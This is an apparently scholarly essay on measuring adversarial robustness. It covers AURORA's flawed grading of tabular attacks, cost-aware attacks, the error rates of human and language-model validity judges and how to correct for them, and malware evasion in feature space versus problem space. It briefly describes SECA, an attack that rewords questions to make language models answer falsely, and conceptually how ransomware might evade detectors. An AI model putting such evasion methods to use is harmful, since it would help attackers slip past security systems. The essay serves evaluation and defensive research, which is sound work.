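| Worst-case grade | 48 | 61 |

Both models classified all 100 clean records correctly, so their accuracy loss under an attack that aims for any wrong class equals the attack's raw success rate. AURORA therefore counts the same wrong answers twice, once with a discount and once without. The neural network's 100% accuracy loss comes from HopSkipJump's unrepaired records, which AURORA discounts to almost nothing in the other count. The accuracy-loss term accounts for 33 of the 39 points the network lost.

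Removing the two faults one at a time gives very different results:

| Worst-case grade | CatBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 48 | 61 |
| With the accuracy loss discounted as well | 48 | 90 |
| Using only A2PM and the repaired attacks | 94 | 90 |

Discounting the accuracy loss helps the neural network but not CatBoost, whose invalid attacks still get through under the huge threshold. Leaving out the unrepaired attacks raises CatBoost's score to 94 and reverses the models' ranking.

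These grades are recalculated from the published table and don't establish that CatBoost is more robust. The best remaining attack succeeded on 9 of 100 records for CatBoost and 11 of 100 for the neural network, a difference well within sampling error. Because different attacks may have succeeded on different records, the number of records vulnerable to at least one untargeted attack could be anywhere from 9 to 15 for CatBoost and from 11 to 13 for the neural network.

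The tests weren't equally strict either, so the two models' scores don't measure quite the same thing. For CatBoost, repair rounded whole-number features and fixed the categories. The neural network's standardised features were no longer whole numbers, so repair fixed only the categories. Silva also let A2PM make larger relative changes to CatBoost's records than to the neural network's.

AURORA's standard grade has a different weakness. It is an average over all the attacks, so an attack that never works raises it. ZOO, which estimates how small changes affect the model's confidence, failed on every record in every version. Removing its results lowers CatBoost's standard grade from 88 to about 83, although the model is unchanged.

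### A second test, with scaled data

Silva and colleagues scaled the numerical features in their follow-up study. They trained a new CatBoost model on four features of the same network data (two numerical features, the protocol, and the connection state) and attacked 1,000 records. The threshold was now about 4, and the discount worked as intended on the HopSkipJump attack. Without repair, the attack changed 81.8% of the model's answers at a distance of 147, and the discount reduced this figure to 0.12%. With repair, it changed 42.9% at a distance of 4.0, and the discount left this figure unchanged.

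But the grade still depended on which attacks the evaluator had run. These are the highest values for each group:

| | Attacks without repair | A2PM and the repaired attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed, before the discount | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| Answers changed, after the discount | 0.12% | 89.2% |
| Targeted success rate, after the discount | 0.14% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy loss, not discounted | 81.1% | 88.6% |
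| Worst-case grade | 73 | 13 |

An evaluator who ran only the first group would rate the model "robust" on AURORA's scale, while one who ran the second would rate it "not robust". The second rating is much more accurate, because A2PM found small changes that fooled the model on nearly nine in ten records.

The discount has the same problem here as filtering, because giving an implausible record a weight near zero assumes that no plausible change to the same original would have worked. Silva and colleagues warn that the grade of 73 isn't an absolute measure of robustness, and present it as an example of how testing with unsuitable attacks could lead a user to misjudge a model.

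The undiscounted accuracy loss made the neural network look too weak in the dissertation, but in this study it is the only reason the grade in the first column isn't almost perfect. If AURORA had discounted the accuracy loss too, the model would have scored 99.9, so correcting the formula alone would have made this result more misleading.

A record that keeps full weight isn't necessarily valid, either. AURORA's rules cover whole numbers and one-hot categories, but not relations between features, which the researchers leave for future work. Switching both the protocol and the connection state gives a distance of 4.0, and AURORA doesn't check whether the new pair can occur together. The repaired HopSkipJump records included connection states that appeared in none of the 1,000 originals.

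### One discount for a whole attack

The "penalise" correction described earlier gives each failure on an invalid input a lower weight. AURORA instead applies one discount to all of an attack's successes. A single median distance per attack reproduces the published results, although Silva and colleagues describe the adjustment as reducing the contribution of individual samples.

This can make the adjusted rate jump. Suppose an attack on 100 records succeeds on 60, and the data have one numerical feature and a threshold of 10. Some successes are at a distance of 5 and the rest at 100:

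| Successes at distance 5 | Successes at distance 100 | Median distance | One discount for the attack | A discount for each record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 29 | 5 | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| 29 | 31 | 100 | 0.4% | 29.2% |

Moving two records from the close group to the distant group lowers AURORA's adjusted rate from 60% to nearly zero. Before the move, 29 distant records count in full because most records are close. After it, 29 close records, which may be realistic attacks, count for almost nothing because most records are distant. If each record is weighted separately, moving the same two records changes the rate by only two points.

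Adding up medians can also hide large changes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 records by changing one of three numerical features by a million in each record, and it changes each feature in 10 records. Each feature is unchanged in the other 20, so all three medians are zero. The attack's distance is then zero, and AURORA applies no discount.

### What the threshold measures

A feature's median measures where its values lie, not how much they vary. For example, suppose the typical loan applicant is 40, has worked for eight years, has three credit accounts and wants to borrow 12,000. If housing status is the only categorical feature, the threshold is 2 + 40 + 8 + 3 + 12,000 = 12,053. An attack that adds 100 years to every applicant's age has a distance of 100, so it keeps its full weight.

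If the lender recorded loans in thousands, the threshold would be 65, and the same attack would keep 52% of its success rate. If it recorded year of birth instead of age, the typical value would be close to 2,000 instead of 40. The threshold would rise by more than 1,900, even though the applicants and the changes to them would be the same.

Scaling reduces the first problem, but it doesn't give each feature a sensible limit of its own. In the follow-up study, about 4 of the threshold's 4.03 units came from the two categorical features and only 0.03 from the two numerical ones. But the threshold applies to the total change, so an attack that leaves the categorical features unchanged can use all 4.03 units on the numerical ones. If the scaled numerical features run from 0 to 1, no change to them could exceed the threshold.

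A better limit would use a measure of spread, such as the range that contains the middle half of the genuine values. Dividing each change by that range would remove the effects of the unit and the starting point. An evaluator could then set a limit for each feature, so that a small change to the loan wouldn't offset an impossible change to the applicant's age.

The treatment of broken categories has a related weakness. In the follow-up, the penalty for each violation is a tenth of the threshold times the number of categorical features, or about 0.8. Setting "rents" to 0.9 and "owns" to 0.1 changes two columns, for a distance of 2. Even if AURORA counts two violations, the total is about 3.6, still below the threshold of 4.03, so the attack would keep its full weight although no applicant has such a housing status. The paper's description suggests that AURORA adds the penalty only if the distance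 already exceeds the threshold, in which case this record would incur none.

This follows partly from Silva's requirement that the adjusted rate stay above zero whenever the original rate was above zero, so as not to lose information. That requirement makes sense for unrealistic inputs, which could still occur, but infeasible inputs can't occur and should have zero weight. Evaluators can avoid the conflict by first removing records that break the domain's rules, then applying any discount only to the rest.

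### Reporting realism beside success

A discounted rate combines how often an attack succeeds with how large its changes are, and readers may want to know these separately. An attack that succeeds on 10% of records using small changes has an adjusted rate of 10%, the same as an attack that succeeds on every record at exactly twice the threshold. The first may be a practical danger, while the second may be impossible to carry out.

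Before AURORA, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) already reported an attack's success rate separately from the average size of its changes. It also gives the average distance from a genuine record to its closest neighbour, which provides a scale. A change of 0.3 is small if neighbouring records are typically 0.5 apart, and large if they are 0.05 apart. The distances give more weight to more important features.

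*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on four kinds of model, using eleven datasets. It reports each attack's success rate and four measures of how noticeable its changes are: proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity. Together these cover how close the altered record is to the original, how few features changed and how well the result fits the distribution of the data. An attack can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, an attack that changes only an applicant's age, but changes it to 140, does well on sparsity and badly on deviation.

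The drawback of reporting several numbers is that they don't always produce a ranking. If one attack succeeds more often and another makes smaller changes, an evaluator has to decide which matters more. In AURORA, that decision is built into the constants of the formula, where few readers will notice it. Reporting the numbers separately, as He and colleagues do, keeps the decision visible.

All of these distances compare a record with its original or with the data as a whole. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) proposes class-specific anomaly detection, which compares the record with genuine members of the class that the model assigned to it. If an attacker alters a rejected loan application until the model approves it, the altered application may look ordinary among all applications, and especially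 among rejected ones, but odd among approved ones.

The method trains a separate detector on the genuine records of each class. The researchers used two kinds of detector, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. The isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that can be separated from the rest in a few splits. The autoencoder, like the automatic image checks described earlier, flags records that it reconstructs badly, here those with an error more than two standard deviations above the class average. An attack's anomaly rate is the share of its outputs that the detector flags, and the evaluator reports this rate beside the success rate.

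The researchers also check why the model gave its answer, using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They flag the altered record if any feature's contribution lies outside the range for genuine training records of the predicted class.

Both rates need a baseline, because the detectors flag some genuine records too, and the SHAP check may flag many. Suppose a class has 500 training records with 100 features each. A new genuine record has a 2 in 501 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum for any one feature. If the features were independent, it would have about a 33% chance of doing so for at least one of the 100. One of the study's datasets, which covers hateful and other Twitter users, is about this size, with 115 features and 544 users in the smaller class. An anomaly rate of 40% would mean little there unless the evaluator knew the rate for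 genuine records.

Genuine records that the model misclassified make the fairest baseline. An application that deserves rejection will often look odd among approved ones, even if nobody has tampered with it. A high anomaly rate may therefore show only that the model misclassified the records, which the evaluator already knew, and not that the records are impossible or unlikely to occur. The method is better suited to measuring how easily a defender could catch an attack, and Itzhakev and colleagues also propose it as a defence.

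### Cost and gain instead of distance

A more basic objection is that attackers may not care how far they move a record. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a fraud detector whose inputs include the transaction amount. Raising a $200 payment to $2,000 is a much larger change than raising it to $201, but the larger payment is worth more to the fraudster if it gets through.

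AURORA would give less weight to the attack that matters more to a bank. With a typical payment of $200 and one category for the device, the threshold is 202. The $201 payment keeps its full weight, while the $2,000 payment, at a distance of 1,800, keeps less than 1%. Both payments are possible and still fraud, so there is no reason to discount either as invalid.

Kireev and colleagues propose two limits to replace distance. Under the first, an attack counts if the attacker can afford it:

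cost of changing *x* into *x′* ≤ budget

Under the second, it counts if it pays well enough:

gain from *x′* − cost of changing *x* into *x′* ≥ required profit

Suppose switching to a device that the detector trusts costs $30. A fraudster who only wants to break even won't do this for a $20 payment but will for a $2,000 one. Costs can also differ by direction, which an ordinary distance can't represent. For example, making a social media account look older may mean buying an old one, while making it look newer may cost almost nothing.

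The choice of limit can change the result a great deal. In one experiment, models detected automated Twitter accounts, and the attacker could buy older accounts, likes and retweets. With a budget of 10,000 per account, the attack fooled three models on an average of 85% of the accounts they had classified correctly. When each attack had to at least break even, the average fell to 22%. The same requirement made less difference on a set of card payments, where it lowered the success rate from 68% with no cost limit to 56%.

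Success rates also treat all errors as equally harmful. If one model lets through 20 frauds worth $10 each and another lets through five worth $1,000 each, the second has the lower attack success rate but loses 25 times as much money. Kireev and colleagues found a related problem on home-loan data, where adversarial training against an attacker with a fixed budget sometimes raised the attacker's average profit per successful attack.

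A limit on the attack's cost still has to be combined with the rules of the domain. The researchers consider only feasible records, and in their experiments they avoided features that depend on one another, so they didn't have to handle the dependencies that make many attacks on tabular data infeasible. They also don't require the correct label to stay the same, because they argue that any feasible attack that achieves the attacker's goal within budget is a threat. That is reasonable for a bank estimating its losses, but an evaluator measuring robust accuracy still has to check whether the correct label has changed.

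Costs and gains are also hard to estimate. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their defences is that the defender has to estimate the attacker's costs, budget and expected gains. A lower bound on costs is enough, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs. A bank can look up the price of a stolen account or a second-hand phone more easily than it can justify a threshold of 1,277,308.

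## Who decides what is valid, and what do their mistakes do to the score?

Filtering, relabelling and discounting all depend on a validity judge, and every judge makes mistakes. The judges were three researchers for the attacked CIFAR-10 images, online readers for the altered reviews, and mined rules for the bank records. Two numbers describe a judge's reliability. Sensitivity is the share of valid inputs it accepts, and specificity is the share of invalid inputs it rejects.

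If most inputs are valid, a judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the invalid ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. About 92.5% of the feedback was valid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right 91% of the time, which is less often than a judge that accepts everything (92.5%).

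### What each kind of judge can detect

| Judge | Can detect | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| People | Images and texts whose class has changed or become unclear | Broken relations between columns of a table, or a malicious program that no longer works |
| Rule checker | Records that break a listed rule | Records that break an unlisted rule, and possible records whose correct label has changed |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Inputs unlike the training data | Convincing members of another class |
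| Language model | Many changes of meaning and, if it accepts images, many visible flaws | Changes that also mislead the classifier |

Rule checkers work best where the rules are part of the task. As Riccio and Tonella point out, a square-root function can reject a negative number, but a classifier of animal photographs will label a car as some animal. Mined rules, such as those for the bank records, are less reliable.

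The two automatic image checks described earlier, DAIV and SelfOracle, are out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. They usually agreed with people, but adding up Riccio and Tonella's counts for all the generators shows how few invalid images they caught:

| Images | Detector | Valid images accepted | Invalid images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DAIV | 321 of 459 (70%) | 0 of 19 |
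| Handwritten digits | SelfOracle | 399 of 459 (87%) | 0 of 19 |
| House numbers | DAIV | 218 of 296 (74%) | 40 of 70 (57%) |
| House numbers | SelfOracle | 249 of 296 (84%) | 29 of 70 (41%) |
| ImageNet | Both | 64 of 64 (100%) | 0 of 6 |

Filtering handwritten digits with either detector would have discarded only valid images. The table also counts a 5 that has become a clear 6 as valid. If such label changes counted as invalid, the detectors' specificity would probably be even lower.

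Language models that accept images have improved as judges. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), five models rated how well generated images matched their descriptions. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.43 to 0.56, while people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.91. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), newer models looked for flaws in generated images. Gemini 3 Pro was right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the best human participant. The two papers used different tasks, though, and finding flaws in an image is different from deciding whether it still shows a particular object, such as a cat.

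*SECA* (2025) is an attack that rewords questions to make a language model give false answers. It uses another model to check that the meaning hasn't changed. This checker accepted every rewording that either of two human annotators accepted. The published percentages, which fit a sample of 52 texts, imply that it rejected 75% of the rewordings one annotator rejected and 68% of those the other rejected.

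### What to ask human raters

The answer options limit raters' specificity. If readers have to guess whether a meaningless review is positive or negative, specificity on such texts is only 50%, compared with 90% when there are ten classes. A "cannot tell" option removes the need to guess, but some raters will choose it for difficult but valid inputs, which lowers sensitivity. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) let participants reject a test because the image was unclear, the prompt was unclear, or for another reason, so an evaluator can separate spoiled images from badly worded questions.

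Language models need a "cannot tell" option too, but they may answer from memory when they should use it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) describes a model that recognises a person and labels them "actor", although the text doesn't mention an occupation. The label is true but isn't based on the text. Likewise, a model judging a famous film review that an attack has made unreadable could label it positive because it remembers the original. Memory seems to cause less trouble when the text contradicts it, since none of the three models in the study gave the remembered answer in that case.

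Time limits mostly affect sensitivity, because hurried raters may reject images they would otherwise recognise. Raters who decide whether an image still shows its class should therefore have as long as they need, as the CIFAR-10 raters did.

Raters also disagree with one another. Researchers often report this with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

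In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people judged whether 150 altered texts kept their meaning. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.63. For example, two people who each accept 60% of inputs will agree on 52% by chance, so if they actually agree on 82%, their kappa is 0.30/0.48, or about 0.63. The study's language-model judge had a kappa of 0.68 with one person and 0.64 with the other. When a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, more labels from single raters won't show who is wrong when they disagree.

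A judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the bad ones. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied pairs of sentences in which only one is meant to be grammatical. They called a pair unsupported if no more than half of the native speakers chose that sentence. On 348 English pairs, language models that had to choose one sentence agreed with the human majority 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But these models found only 9% to 20% of the unsupported pairs, while a single person found 47%. Models that rated each sentence separately found 38% to 52%, but they also rejected more good pairs. Only 19 of the English pairs were unsupported, so these detection rates are rough.

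Adding human raters mainly reduces false alarms. On the 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, one rater found 50% of the unsupported pairs and a majority vote of five found 49%, but the share of flagged pairs that were unsupported rose from 22% with one rater to 43% with five.

### Correcting the share of valid inputs

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how many inputs are valid without knowing which ones. Write *v* for the true valid share, which is 1 − λ in the earlier notation. The judge accepts some valid inputs correctly and some invalid ones by mistake:

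accepted share = sensitivity × *v* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *v*)

Collecting the terms in *v* gives

accepted share = *v* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore

*v* = (accepted share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, proposed for estimating how common a disease is. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 66% of 1,000 altered inputs. Then *v* = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6, or 60%:

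| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Invalid | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Even after an evaluator discards the rejected inputs, 120 of the 660 accepted ones (18%) are invalid.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade answers as right or wrong. In its main example, which uses the same error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out when 75% of the answers are actually right. The share graded as right is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above.

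The correction has no solution if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then accepts valid and invalid inputs equally often. It can also give impossible results. The judge in the example should accept between 30% and 90% of any large set of inputs. If it accepted 25%, the formula would give a valid share of −8%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a result can arise when the assumed error rates are wrong or come from data that don't carry over to the new study.

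### Why accuracy needs its own correction

Knowing that 60% of the inputs are valid doesn't tell the evaluator how well the classifier did on them. Suppose that the classifier in the example labels 420 of the 600 valid inputs correctly, so its valid-only accuracy is 70%. It also keeps the original label on 160 of the 400 invalid inputs. The judge wrongly accepts 120 invalid inputs and wrongly rejects 60 valid ones. The filtered score depends on which inputs these are:

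| The judge's mistakes | Original label kept on accepted inputs | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|
| Are unrelated to the classifier's answers | 378 valid + 48 invalid = 426 | 426/660 = 64.5% |
| Favour the classifier as much as possible | 420 valid + 120 invalid = 540 | 540/660 = 81.8% |
| Harm it as much as possible | 360 valid + 0 invalid = 360 | 360/660 = 54.5% |

Sensitivity, specificity and the accepted share are the same in all three rows, so the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 60% each time. It can't distinguish a score that is 12 points too high from one that is 15 points too low.

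The evaluator can find out by auditing a random sample. For each input in the sample, careful raters decide whether it is valid, and the evaluator records that decision beside the judge's verdict and the classifier's answer. The judge's verdict and the classifier's answer are already known for all 1,000 inputs, so the audit only has to estimate the valid share within each combination. If the judge's mistakes favour the classifier as much as possible, a typical audit of 200 inputs would look like this:

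| Judge's verdict | Classifier keeps the original label | All inputs | Audited | Valid in the audit | Estimated valid inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Yes | 540 | 108 | 84 | 420 |
| Accepted | No | 120 | 24 | 24 | 120 |
| Rejected | Yes | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected | No | 300 | 60 | 12 | 60 |

The estimated valid-only accuracy is (420 + 0) / (420 + 120 + 0 + 60) = 70%, which is correct. The 95% range is about 66% to 74%. Using the same 200 human decisions without the other 800 inputs would widen it to about 62% to 78%. The audit has to cover rejected inputs and apparent passes too. If the raters had looked only at accepted inputs, they would have missed the 60 valid failures that the judge rejected, and the estimate would have been 420/540, or 78%.

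### How much can a small audit show?

The number of invalid inputs in the audit often matters more than the audit's total size. Edwards and colleagues describe a study of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% of whom tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The researchers took the test's error rates from a separate study of 253 people, only 32 of whom didn't have HIV. One of those 32 tested positive, which gave a specificity of 97%. The corrected estimate of HIV prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the estimate would have been 5.6%.

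The checker in *SECA* has the same problem. Its specificity of 75% corresponds to 21 rejections among 28 texts that one annotator considered invalid, so the 95% range is 57% to 87%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval for the corrected share performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an improved version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts used to estimate each error rate. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 audited ones, this interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did.

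The same researchers tested it on human votes about which of two chatbots answered better. Its intervals for six chatbots' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the correction with prediction-powered inference, or PPI. PPI starts with the accepted share of the unaudited inputs and subtracts the judge's average error in the audit. A refinement called PPI++ starts with the audit instead:

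*v* = valid share in the audit + *w* × (accepted share of the rest − accepted share in the audit)

The weight *w* says how far to trust the judge. Setting it to 1 gives PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Using their variance formulas on the earlier example, with 200 audited inputs and 800 others, gives these 95% margins for the valid share of 60%:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| The audit alone | ±6.8 points |
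| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.2 points |
| PPI | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight, *w* = 0.51 | ±5.6 points |

Here the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than one that ignores the judge. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one based only on the same number of human labels, even with unlimited machine judgements. None of the seven language models they tested on the chatbot votes was accurate enough, though one was on an easier set of comparisons.

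Rogan-Gladen has the advantage that the audit doesn't need the same share of valid inputs as the test. An evaluator might audit the outputs of one attack and reuse the judge's error rates for another attack that produces more invalid inputs. In Lee and colleagues' simulation of such a shift, their estimate stayed unbiased while PPI did not. Reusing the error rates works only if they are the same for both attacks. When the audit is a random sample of the test set, PPI++ is the better choice.

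Sometimes an evaluator knows only roughly how accurate the judge is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate, subject to constraints, and allows them to differ between kinds of output. A simpler check is to calculate the valid share at the extremes of the judge's plausible accuracy. If sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and specificity is between 0.6 and 0.8, an accepted share of 66% means the valid share could be between 47% and 71%.

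### Judges that treat two classifiers differently

Attacks usually produce different inputs for each classifier, and one set may be harder to judge than the other. Suppose that 60% of the inputs in each set are valid, but the judge rejects 70% of the invalid inputs in the first set and only 50% in the second. It accepts 66% of the first set and 74% of the second. An evaluator who used the first set's error rates for both would estimate valid shares of 60% and 73%, even though the true shares are equal.

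Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case among biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of a third language model, used as the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% range that excluded zero.

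The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error. Using separate error rates for the two models gave an estimate near zero, but with a range of −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or the difference is large.

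Jain and colleagues also assume that each judge's error rates are stable. They estimated the error rates of all 14 judges jointly with the accuracy of the models that wrote the feedback, using human labels for five of those models. The largest error in their estimates was 1.2 percentage points, but they could check this only on the six models with human labels, all doing the same task. In tests of chatbots, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for a judge's false alarms can change which attack looks strongest.

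### When the judge resembles the classifier

If an evaluator used the classifier itself as the judge and accepted an altered image only when the classifier still gave the original label, every failure would be removed and the filtered score would be 100%. A different network trained on similar data can cause a milder version of this problem. As with the "teacher" network described earlier, a pattern that fools both networks can raise the score, because the judge rejects a valid image that the classifier got wrong. The score also rises if both networks miss a change that turns a 3 into a 5, because the judge accepts the image and the classifier gets credit for answering "3".

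Tang and Qu measured this effect by testing ten language models and using other language models as judges. Their main judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each sentence separately. Among pairs that people supported, the tested models were 18.9 points less accurate on those the judge rejected than on those it accepted. Removing every rejected pair raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference.

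Some of that gap arises because certain pairs are difficult for both people and models. Pairs that a single person rejected were also harder for the models, by 13.7 points. But the gap was 5 to 19 points larger for each of the seven automated judges than for one person. A replication in Dutch, with the method fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points for the main judge.

The Quebec French results show that a judge can remove most of the invalid items from a test set and still bias the score. The main judge removed 85 of the 112 unsupported pairs, leaving only 2% of the accepted pairs unsupported. But it also removed 341 of the 1,581 good pairs, and these tended to be ones the tested models got wrong. The ranking of the ten models barely changed, probably because the judge resembled all of them to a similar degree. An evaluator comparing an ordinary image classifier with a robust one can't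 assume the judge resembles both equally, so the ranking could change.

Using several language models as judges helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. No voting rule can correct an item that every judge gets wrong.

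A voting rule can still correct a shared tendency to accept too much. In Jain and colleagues' study, a majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19% of the invalid feedback. A rule that rejected feedback when at least four models objected to it caught 31%, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to choose the threshold of four.

Switching to another kind of automated judge may not make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised grading models and general language models made many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) advises checking each pairing of judge and tested model against known answers. For a robustness test, that means auditing a random sample of the altered inputs separately for each classifier.

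## Is the uncorrected score still useful as a worst case?

An evaluator who distrusts all these corrections might keep the uncorrected score as a worst case. If a classifier labels 50% of inputs correctly when the attack can make any change within the budget, it should do at least as well against attackers with fewer options. This reasoning holds under three conditions, which evaluators can sometimes meet for images but seldom for programs or network traffic.

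### What evaluators gain by keeping it

Raw scores are quick and easy to compute. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, timed several attacks on malware detectors. Projected gradient descent took 0.002 seconds to alter the list of numbers that describes a program. AIMED, an attack that edits the program itself and runs it to check that it still works, took 45.3 seconds per program. For 1,500 programs, the totals are 3 seconds and about 19 hours. AIMED also needs an isolated machine so that the malware can't damage the evaluator's own system.

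Anyone can also check a raw score without first agreeing on which inputs are valid. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim about robustness has to be falsifiable, and that an exact budget makes it falsifiable. For example, Yu and colleagues kept to the original 8/255 budget in their attack on dummy classes, so their result refuted the defence's reported score even if some altered images no longer showed their original class. Choosing the budget also takes judgement, but evaluators do it once and in public instead of separately for each image.

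An attack can also find failures that ordinary testing misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas an attack searches for it directly.

### When the raw score is a lower bound

For each original input *x*, write *S(x)* for all the altered inputs that the budget permits, and *A(x)* for those that a real attacker could produce. The raw score is a true lower bound on accuracy against real attackers if:

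1. *S(x)* contains everything in *A(x)*.
2. Every input in *A(x)* still deserves the original label.
3. The search finds a damaging input in *S(x)* whenever one exists.

In that case, a classifier that gives the original label to every input in *S(x)* also gives it to every input in *A(x)*, where that label is correct. The share of originals that pass the test on *S(x)* therefore can't exceed the share that pass on *A(x)*.

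The bound still holds if *S(x)* also contains many invalid inputs, such as impossible loan records or images that no real attacker would make, because failures on them can only lower the score. Label-changing inputs break the bound only if a real attacker can produce them.

Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel shows how the first condition can fail. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people barely notice such a shift, although it is a large change by the usual measures. If a pixel of value 40 sits beside one of value 200, the shift changes a value by 160 steps, which is 20 times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A classifier could be perfectly robust within that budget and still fail on the shifted photograph.

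Enlarging the budget to 160 steps would include the shift, but the bound, though true, would be almost useless. The attacker could then turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier could score above 10% on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes.

The provably robust digit classifier described earlier doesn't meet the second condition. Its proof covers every change within the budget, so the search can't have missed anything. But people can turn most of the digits into different ones within the same budget. The guaranteed score of 87% therefore isn't a lower bound on the share of correct answers, which could be 25% or less.

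The third condition failed in Silva and colleagues' test of a network-traffic model. HopSkipJump, which could change any feature by any amount, changed 81.8% of the model's answers, while A2PM, which had to keep to realistic patterns, changed 89.2%. An attack with more freedom should do at least as well, so HopSkipJump must have missed some records it could have used to change the model's answers. An evaluator who took its result as a worst case would have expected the model to keep at least 18.2% of its answers, but the model kept only 10.8% under A2PM.

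Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of result hardness inversion, and describe scores from incomplete searches as bounds "in the wrong direction". By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 defences in total were weaker than their developers had reported. One common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction in which an attack should move, so the attack stalls even though the damaging inputs still exist.

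### Changing the numbers and changing the program

The first condition is especially hard to check when a classifier's inputs are features computed from another object. Suppose a malware detector receives three numbers for each program: 1 or 0 for whether it calls a function that encrypts files, the number of functions it imports, and its size in kilobytes. A ransomware program, which locks its victims' files by encrypting them, has the values (1, 40, 300).

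An attack on these features may find that the detector classifies (0, 40, 300) as harmless. But the ransomware's author would have to remove the encryption to get a 0 in the first position, and the program would no longer do its job. The author could instead import 60 functions that the program never uses. That raises the second number to 100, but it also makes the file larger, say 420 kilobytes. The attack then works only if the detector classifies (1, 100, 420) as harmless, regardless of how it classifies (1, 100, 300).

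Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call such unintended changes side-effect features. They distinguish the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real objects. There is usually no procedure for turning an altered list of numbers back into a working program. *REPLICANT* (2026), a paper on evading malware detectors, summarises their four requirements for an attack on the object itself:

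- The attacker can carry out the changes in practice.
- The program still does what it did before.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

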